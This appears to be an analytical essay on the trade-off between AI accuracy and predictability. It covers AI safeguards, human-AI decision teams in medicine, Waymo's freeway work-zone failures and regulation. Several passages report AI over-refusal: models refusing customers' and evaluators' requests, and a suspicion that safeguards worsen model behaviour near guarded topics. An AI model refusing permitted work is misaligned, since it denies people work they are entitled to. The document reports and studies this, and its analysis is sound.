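Mattsson and colleagues expect market pressure to discourage deliberately weaker advice. Safeguards raise a company's computing costs and drive away some customers, while many of the people they protect are not its customers.

There are signs of this pressure. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic moving in opposite directions as both prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, while Anthropic responded to complaints about cost, data sharing and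 refusals. A more precise classifier can reduce refusals by raising fewer false alarms, without letting more danger through. But Anthropic's update combined greater precision with looser rules, and its published percentages don't separate the effects of the two.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To earn that back, the leading developers have to outpace one another and stop customers from moving to cheaper models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, told Mills he doesn't believe companies can safely keep making AI more powerful, but Akshay Krishnaswamy of the software company Palantir thinks they can work out how. Mills also notes that companies could face civil or criminal liability for unsafe products, which would give them a financial reason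 to accept some of the cost of safety measures.

One company's restraint may also achieve little if a competitor takes the business. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives the example of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over military use. The department cut its use of Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

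A developer can also decide not to release a model, and the public then loses all the benefits it could have provided. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be safely released. The report is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

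A developer that withholds a model from the public can still benefit from using it internally. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for programming and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release.

Both companies replied to the November report. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It added that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The delay is evidence of some willingness to give up speed for security, but neither company named a level of risk at which it would stop.

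### What would settle the size of the cost

Comparing Fable with Mythos is a good way to measure how much safeguards lower performance, because the two are the same model except where Fable's safeguards intervene. Testers could give both the same tasks and calculate f × g from only those on which the safeguards intervened. Comparing overall averages is much less efficient. With a standard error of about two points for each model's average, the gap between them has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and measuring it to within one point would take roughly 30 times as many runs.

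Outsiders can't measure how much safety measures lower a model's performance without the company's help. They would need access to the model with and without those measures, and a record of every intervention. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test questions or sent them to Opus 4.8.

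The evidence on safety training lacks a comparison of the same commercial model before and after the training, on tests with thousands of questions and over several training runs. Such a comparison would settle whether losses of two or three questions are real. Measuring over-refusal requires real requests sorted by profession, with specialists deciding which ones were harmless. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse. If many teams pooled those records and added the time they lost to each refusal, they would have better evidence than the Hugging Face anecdote.

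Safeguards against misuse may also do harm that none of these measurements would capture. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that”*, simeon_c (2026) suspects that they make models behave worse towards ordinary users whenever a topic comes close to a forbidden one. The suspicion is based on a single incident, but simeon_c proposes experiments to test it. Researchers would write prompts ranging from those bordering on cybersecurity to those plainly unrelated, and check whether misbehaviour increases near the guarded subject. They would repeat the test on versions of a model with weaker and stronger safeguards, some trained into the model and some added as filters. If the misbehaviour appeared only in the heavily guarded versions, the safeguards would be creating a safety problem, which developers would have to count alongside the lost performance.

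## Whether a more predictable system gives its users better results

London accepted that a less accurate system could be the right choice if it brought patients some other benefit. The most likely benefit is that the person using it makes better decisions. Doctors, judges and drivers often decide whether to act on a system's output, so a less accurate system can still produce better results if its users know when to overrule it.

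Suppose a doctor accepts a system's answer in some cases and works out her own in the rest. The two of them then make

team errors = the system's errors in the cases she accepts + her errors in the cases she takes over.

When a user takes over a case, the system's errors in that case only waste her time. A less accurate system is therefore worth having if people make better use of its answers, or if its errors occur where people will catch them.

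### From an accurate diagnosis to a healthier patient

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to London that a diagnosis helps a patient only through what doctors do with it, and that doctors may ignore or misuse a black-box system. They cite research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to keep rejecting a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Researchers find it most often among experts and people who have seen the program make a mistake, and when the program seems opaque.

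A less accurate model could give better results if its users follow it more often. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors working alone are right 80% of the time, a black-box model 92%, and a readable model 89%. If the doctors follow the black box in 40% of cases and the readable model in 80%, and choose those cases without regard to who is right, they reach 84.8% accuracy with the black box and 87.2% with the readable model.

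Some doctors also want less from a system than its makers assume. In an interview study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, a participant said a tool for marking suspicious areas of an image "doesn't have to be very accurate", because a pathologist would look at those areas anyway. Hatherley and colleagues think developers should respect doctors' preference for readable systems even if it is only a prejudice, because a tool helps nobody if it isn't used. They say that preferring accuracy can itself be a "lethal prejudice", a phrase they take from London, whose view they dispute.

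London objects to a blanket preference for simple models, and Hatherley and colleagues object to a blanket preference for accurate ones, so evidence that one kind of system made patients healthier should persuade both. In 2023 Hatherley and colleagues pointed out that such evidence was lacking for even the most accurate systems, but they had none for interpretable systems either.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe how a readable model might improve a doctor's judgement. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and the model recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. In another case, she might find that the model had made a mistake. With a black box, she could only accept or overrule the recommendation, without learning why it differed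 from her own.

Lim and colleagues count this as one reason to prefer readable models, but they think a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it. They are wary of instead having a language model write a justification for whatever a black box recommends. They compare this to a doctor hiring a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions, because the arguments would sound good whether or not the doctor was right.

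*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of 34 publications, found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. The review argues that doctors can judge a black-box model by how developers tested it and by whether their patient resembles the people in its training data. It adds that explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall. That is true of accuracy, but the most accurate model may not lead to the fewest errors when doctors work with it.

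### A better model and a worse team

Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 scans with the help of a model that is 90% accurate. She has learned that it does badly on patients with metal implants, so she reads their scans herself, gets 5% of them wrong, and accepts the model's answer on the rest. The developer then releases an update that is 95% accurate, but while it is much better on patients with implants, it is worse on children.

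| Scans | Number | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with implants | 200 | 90 | 10 |
| Children | 200 | 4 | 34 |
| Everyone else | 600 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

With the old model, the doctor makes 10 errors on the implant scans and accepts 10 of the model's errors elsewhere, for a total of 20. If she keeps the same habits after the update, the total is 10 + 34 + 6 = 50. The team then makes two and a half times as many errors as before, even though the model makes half as many.

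If she notices the change and reads the children's scans instead of the implant scans, the total falls to 26, which is still worse than 20 for the same amount of reading. The old model gave better results with her because nearly all its failures fell in a group she could recognise and handle.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of updates with a game in which online workers sorted objects as defective or sound with help from an AI assistant called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. A worker could also ask for a guaranteed correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

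Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got a version of Marvin that was 85% accurate. They earned more than workers who had no update when the new version made only some of the old errors, such as those on small blue squares. They earned less when it made errors on objects Marvin used to get right, because they had to learn the pattern of its errors again. Players couldn't judge the objects for themselves, so the game may overstate how much such new errors would hurt experts. A doctor, for example, might notice an absurd reading of a child's scan.

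Ordinary retraining often fixes some errors and introduces others. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 records and then on 5,000. The later models were always better overall, but they were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the earlier models had got right. They call this share the *compatibility score*. A high score is not enough to protect users. In the scan example, it could be as high as 97%, because the 30 extra errors on children are few compared with the 900 scans the old model read correctly.

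Developers can keep more of the old successes by changing what training minimises to

ordinary loss + λ × (loss on the cases the old model got right),

where a larger λ makes new errors more costly. In the experiments, developers could get a good part of the way to full compatibility with little loss of accuracy, and the rest cost more. For updates, at least, some predictability is cheap.

Users do adapt over time. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that teams' performance drops after an update and eventually returns to its old level, but warns that people may take longer to adjust when they can't see what has changed. In the speech translation experiment in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people gradually got better at asking for a new translation only when they needed one.

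Users can be slow to learn how accurate a system is, however. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy only half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, a typical participant would have lowered it only to about 70%. If a company updates its model every few weeks, its users may therefore never have time to correct their estimates.

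Language models are also hard for users to predict because people use them for so many different tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people judging whether a model would answer one question correctly after seeing it succeed or fail on another. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them. A strong model's successes can lead people to trust it with questions that it gets wrong.

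### Training a model to be a good partner

If only the accepted cases matter, developers could train for those and let accuracy fall elsewhere. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried this with a simulated user. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and the user pays λ points for solving a case herself, which she does correctly with probability a. She should accept the model's answer when its confidence is at least

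a − λ / (1 + β).

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the expected score of the user and model as a team, calculated from the model's own confidence. In the main experiments, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one. The user always got the task right when she did it herself, but lost half a point for the effort, so she accepted the model's answer when its confidence was at least 75%. On records of hospital deaths, this training lowered a linear model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and raised the expected score from 0.694 to 0.760.

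The points the team would actually have earned, however, fell on all four real datasets, for both linear models and neural networks. On the hospital records they fell from 0.800 to 0.765 per case. On the reoffending records and on FICO's loan records, one of the two credit datasets, both retrained models left the team with almost exactly 0.5 points per case. A person who makes no mistakes would earn 0.5 by ignoring the model and solving every case herself, with 0.5 points deducted for each. The training had apparently lowered those models' confidence so much that the simulated user stopped relying on them.

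Team scores did rise clearly on one artificial dataset built to show the effect. The experiment therefore confirms that the most accurate model does not always produce the best team score, but it gives developers no reason yet to give up accuracy on real data.

### Whether people catch a readable model's mistakes

To engage critically with a model, people must notice when its reasoning doesn't fit the case in front of them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

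People who saw the model's formula, which used two facts about each apartment, were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people given a black-box model that used eight facts, although following the model's predictions would have made their estimates more accurate.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Anyone reading it could in principle have seen why, yet people who saw a formula corrected this price less than people who saw only the prediction. The result held in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average.

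The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where everyone wrote down an estimate before seeing the model. The participants were not experts and nobody's health was at stake, so doctors might do better. But the warning helped people catch the error more than the formula did, and developers can also add warnings to a black-box model.

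*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes AI Consult, a Kenyan tool that checks clinicians' decisions in the background. It shows a green light if all seems well, yellow for advice and red for something they must review. Such a tool protects patients only from problems it detects.

Studies of doctors have mostly tested explanations that developers add to a black box, such as highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when highlighting was added, though the gain from highlighting could easily be chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76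 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. Of the 76, 34 improved and 20 got worse.

An average gain can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a deliberately biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations had a fair number of errors. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust bad advice.

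Lim and colleagues answer that Jabbour's team blamed poor design and clinicians' unfamiliarity with AI, and recommended addressing both. That is a fair reading, but it implies that an explanation alone is not enough to protect patients.

This doesn't undermine the pneumonia team's use of interpretability, because its members were developers who searched a whole model for bad rules before any patient depended on it. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes has a much harder job, and the experiments give little reason to expect that she will catch the faults the developers missed.

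### Doctors and language models

Many language models support their answers with links to sources that users can check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how 46 physicians used one such system, CORA, on questions about skin disease. Each physician answered a question, saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones, but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

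The table covers the cases in which either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

When CORA was wrong and its sources looked convincing, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues see this as a serious safety risk. But relying on the sources was a sensible policy, because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements (84%) where a source seemed to support it. By trusting it in those cases, physicians gained 93 correct answers and lost 15. The policy is dangerous only if those 15 errors do far more harm than the 93 corrections prevent, and the study did not measure harm. The study also did not assign good and bad sources at random,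 so the plausibility of a wrong answer may have both made its sources look convincing and changed the physician's mind.

The opposite problem, ignoring good advice, may be just as common. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) randomly varied whether 101 American physicians could use AI as they wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions by how much they would help or harm, so serious mistakes counted more than trivial ones.

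AI improved the physicians' plans, but the plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. Plans that included everything it suggested would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's suggestions each contained useful things that the other lacked.

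Other trials fit this pattern. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' performance whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

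These results weaken the case for giving up accuracy to gain predictability. Overruling a system reduces errors only where the person is more accurate than the system, and there are fewer such cases with stronger models. In the scan example, the doctor got better results with the old model because it was wrong on 45% of implant scans and she was wrong on only 5%. If a new model were wrong on 1% of every kind of scan, she would get the best results by accepting all its answers, even if she barely understood it.

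Wrong advice also does less damage in some settings than these studies might suggest. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI that reads lung tissue. Pathologists changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 0.6% of the readings they did with AI, and in 0.2% of those readings they did so by adopting the AI's mistake. Even that rate matters for cancer patients, but a less accurate model would be safer only if it avoided nearly all of those errors and added few of its own.

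### Measuring the effect on patients

Better decisions in a study may not make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first large randomised trials to check whether they do. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics and assigned 103 clinical officers, non-physicians who treat patients, to use their record system with or without a language model's help.

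ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference well within chance. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans, and an independent review found no sign that the tool had caused harm. The better notes and plans didn't come with fewer treatment failures, which supports Hatherley and colleagues' warning against inferring health benefits from better performance on paper. The tool may still have had a modest benefit, but treatment failed too rarely for the trial to detect one. Epocrates reports that detecting it would take more than 100,000 patients.

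The trial compared AI with no AI. None of the experiments on doctors gave some an interpretable model and others a more accurate black box, the choice on which London disagrees with Hatherley and colleagues. Such a trial would need a third group that used the black box with warnings about unusual cases, since warnings may provide most of the protection people expect from an interpretable model. It would have to run for months, so that doctors could learn where each system fails, and include an update partway through.

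The researchers should also choose patients whose treatment often fails. By the standard formula, a two-group trial needs about 146,000 patients in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth reduction in treatment failure if 2% of treatments fail, but only about 12,000 if 20% do. Both numbers would be somewhat higher in practice because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. A trial of that size would still miss rare errors. To study those, researchers could give the same doctors simulated cases in which each system makes its known mistakes, and count how many the doctors catch.

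If patients did better when their doctors used the interpretable model, Hatherley and colleagues would have the evidence they lacked in 2023, and the result would meet London's condition for choosing the less accurate system. If patients did best when their doctors used the black box with warnings, hospitals could keep its accuracy and leave interpreting models to developers and auditors.

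## What regulators require, and the case of driverless cars

A passenger in a driverless car can't overrule it the way a doctor can overrule a diagnostic model, so the company that runs the car and the officials who license it have to decide in advance where it may drive. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, although the company reports that they have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is an average for city driving, while the DMV was responding to one kind of failure on freeways.

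### Cars in closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway work zone, and on 19 April this happened five more times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo described these 13 entries in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. Waymo attributed the entries to software that sometimes failed to recognise a work zone and sometimes put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards.

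Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles through a software update. The update improved recognition of work zones, gave work zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June. The cars first returned to freeways on 25 June according to the filing, but in late July according to news reports.

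Waymo's cars then entered closed freeway lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the two events that the DMV cited. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of the attempt spread widely.

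The DMV imposed its restriction on 11 November. It called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present. It said this had continued after the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents. The order covers both passenger service and driverless testing on all California freeways, but Waymo may still operate on other streets.

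To return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will keep the restriction if it finds remaining faults. It has given no timetable, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

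Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with officials to resume. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply, but continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept given 24 entries in seven months, including 11 after a repair meant to prevent them.

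On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which Rivers reports cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One deals with closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no fix yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways. The other followed a collision at an intersection, where a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

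NHTSA is also asking whether an update from late 2025 stopped the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. If investigators confirm this, Waymo will have had two separate faults that remained after a first repair.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo publishes its crash record on a safety page that it updates regularly. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with fewer in Austin and Atlanta. The page compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

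| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 that human drivers would have had, and in about three serious ones, compared with 58. The totals include every crash, whoever caused it.

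The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo's analysts count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where its cars mainly operate, which excludes freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so a national average would have misstated the comparison in both cities.

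Another adjustment, for unreported crashes, favours Waymo. Companies that run driverless cars must report even minor contact, but NHTSA estimates that people don't report roughly 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's analysts therefore raise the human injury rate. Without the adjustment, that rate would be about 2.56 and the difference would be 74% instead of 82%. The analysts make no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and those differences are at least as large.

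Waymo's own staff did the analysis. They use crash reports that federal rules require, publish the list of crashes and the mileage so others can repeat the calculation, and have described their methods in peer-reviewed papers. Outsiders still depend on the company for the number of miles. A separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than among people driving recent models. That partly answers Koopman and Widen's worry that new robotaxis look safer because ordinary cars are old.

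There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets. Only a very large error could erase a 74% difference, and it would also have to affect the data on airbag deployments and insurance claims. There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo does not report them separately because it has driven too few miles. Its 271 million miles are just short of the number Kalra and Paddock's formula requires for a fleet that has never had a fatal crash.

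### What the average leaves out

None of the work-zone entries caused a collision, so these figures don't include them. An earlier edition of Waymo's page, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, also reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes. The 13 entries in April and May happened between the two editions, and the figure did not change.

The 13 entries would hardly have changed the average even if they had been very dangerous. If one in 20 such entries led to a serious injury, the 13 would add 0.65 expected serious crashes to the three that happened, and the 95% reduction would become about 94%. These cars could therefore put a work crew in grave danger while their average safety record stayed excellent.

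The same arithmetic applies to freeways as a whole. Waymo's benchmark leaves them out, and the company acknowledges that it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Suppose 5% of its miles were on freeways, where human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and Waymo's cars have two. Across all roads, Waymo would still have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, despite being twice as dangerous on freeways. Nothing suggests that its cars are that dangerous there, but the published average could not rule it out.

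The average also combines years of different software, which limits what it shows about the current cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this point in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo answers that splitting the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes in each to compare.

Cars that share software can all make the same mistake when they meet the same conditions. Seven of them drove into closed lanes on a single day in May, whereas seven human drivers would be unlikely to misread the same cones together. Shared software also lets engineers fix every car quickly once they find a real solution. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in two weeks, although in this case the fix did not hold.

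A fair test of the cars in work zones would divide the number of times they entered a closure by the number of closures they encountered. Eleven entries in 1,000 closures would be a failure rate of just over 1%, while eleven in 100,000 would be about one in 9,000. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published how many closures the cars encountered, or how often human drivers make the same mistake. The DMV's case is therefore stronger as a judgement that a known fault persisted after a repair than as a comparison with human drivers.

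Before Waymo releases new software, it relies on a safety case that sets limits for different hazards and is meant to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". It uses the crash record afterwards as a check, not as proof that a car is safe enough. Waymo had concluded after the June update that its cars were ready for freeways, so by this standard the freeway incidents count against its own argument for release.

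### What the restriction costs

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, keeping them off freeways may hurt someone. Passengers can take a slower Waymo trip on city streets, where its record is good, but some will choose a car with a human driver.

The expected weekly cost in serious crashes is

M × (h − w),

where M is the number of freeway miles that people now drive instead, in millions, and h and w are the rates of serious crashes per million miles for people and for Waymo on those roads. In a post on its figures to December 2025, Waymo estimated that at just over 4 million miles a week, its cars prevented about one serious crash every eight days. Nobody outside the company knows what share of those miles was on freeways. If a tenth was, and people now drive all of it, M is 0.4. With the city-street difference of 0.2, the cost is 0.08 serious crashes a week, or one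 every 12 weeks. The true figure is probably lower, since people crash less often per mile on freeways than in cities and some passengers will stay with Waymo.

The restriction also removes a danger. The 11 autumn entries happened within 40 days, or about 1.9 a week. On these assumptions, the restriction prevents more serious crashes than it causes if an entry has more than about a 4% chance of ending in one. The record is too small to establish whether the risk is that high, because 24 entries without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per entry, by the 3/n rule or its exact form. That calculation also assumes the entries were independent, which they were not.

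So the restriction may slightly raise or lower expected injuries. The effect is small largely because the DMV made the order narrow. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, which account for nearly all of its measured benefit. A ban on all its driving would have been far harder to defend because, by the same figures, it could have led to an additional serious crash every eight or nine days if people had driven all those miles instead.

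A long restriction could do more harm, because Waymo would learn to drive on freeways more slowly. Testing with specialists at the wheel limits that delay and is also a safer way to find out whether the next repair works.

### Permits and recalls in the United States

The DMV acted on a recurring hazard in one setting, without needing to show that Waymo's cars were worse than people. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the state's updated rules add safety criteria for permits, standards for staff who assist cars remotely, and wider duties to report data. Officials can also close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, and a company whose cars enter it anyway may face permit restrictions or suspension.

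Federal law similarly requires a manufacturer to recall a vehicle whose defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the defect has not yet hurt anyone. In the July filing, Waymo said the risk was that driving at speed in a freeway work zone makes collisions more likely. It listed the defect as present in 100% of the affected vehicles and did not factor in its low crash rate elsewhere.

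A better average therefore does not excuse an unpredictable failure under either set of rules, but it can affect the remedy. Officials who believed the cars were dangerous everywhere would have had little reason to leave them on city streets.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", rather than average drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with the vehicles than without them.

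A careful and competent driver is sober and watches the road, but Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. The company judges how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. But it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs. Its cars would probably meet the British standard on city streets if officials used crash rates to judge them.

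They could also judge it by conduct. A careful and competent driver does not drive past a line of cones into a lane where people are working. A car that does so repeatedly has fallen below the standard in that situation, even if it rarely crashes. The Act partly supports this reading, because it requires a vehicle to be able to travel legally as well as safely, with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

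Whether a good average can make up for a strange failure therefore depends on how ministers write the principles. It can if they set one overall level of safety, but not if they set a level for each kind of situation. The government asked for evidence on this in 2025. It planned small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and the full system for the second half of 2027.

### Acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act

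The AI Act applies its strictest safety rules to systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act lists backup systems as one way to achieve robustness.

The rule on risk management bears more directly on averages. Developers must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. If a tool finds more cancers than its rivals but sometimes misreads scans of patients with metal implants, its better average would not make up for an unacceptable risk to those patients.

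The requirement is weaker for failures that nobody foresees, because a developer can't assess a hazard it hasn't identified. The Act's rules on testing, human oversight and monitoring after release are meant to compensate for this. The Act also sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk, so much depends on technical standards and the people who apply them.

Under the Act's original text, these duties applied from 2 August 2026 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval from an outside body, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Cars and aircraft stay under their own safety laws, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules on AI to those laws.

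### Benefit against risk in medical devices

American rules for medical devices most readily allow good average performance to justify some risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a device reasonably safe when the probable benefits to health from its intended use "outweigh any probable risks". Its reviewers consider how large and how likely each benefit and harm is, what other treatments exist, and how uncertain the evidence is.

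Such a sum can favour a device that sometimes fails badly. If a system finds 50 more cancers per 10,000 patients and misses five that a doctor would have caught, the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. Reviewers can ask for warnings about the cases the device handles badly, which makes a known weakness easier to accept. An unpredictable failure counts against the device as uncertainty but doesn't automatically rule it out. London's argument about medicine fits this approach well.

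Most AI devices in the United States reach the market by another route, in which the maker shows that a device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Even if the new device performs better on average, its maker may still have to address an error that the older one did not make, if that error raises new safety questions.

The FDA can also approve some updates in advance. Under a law passed in December 2022, a maker can ask it to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the effect on benefits and risks. After approval, the maker can release a version that stays within the plan without filing a new application.

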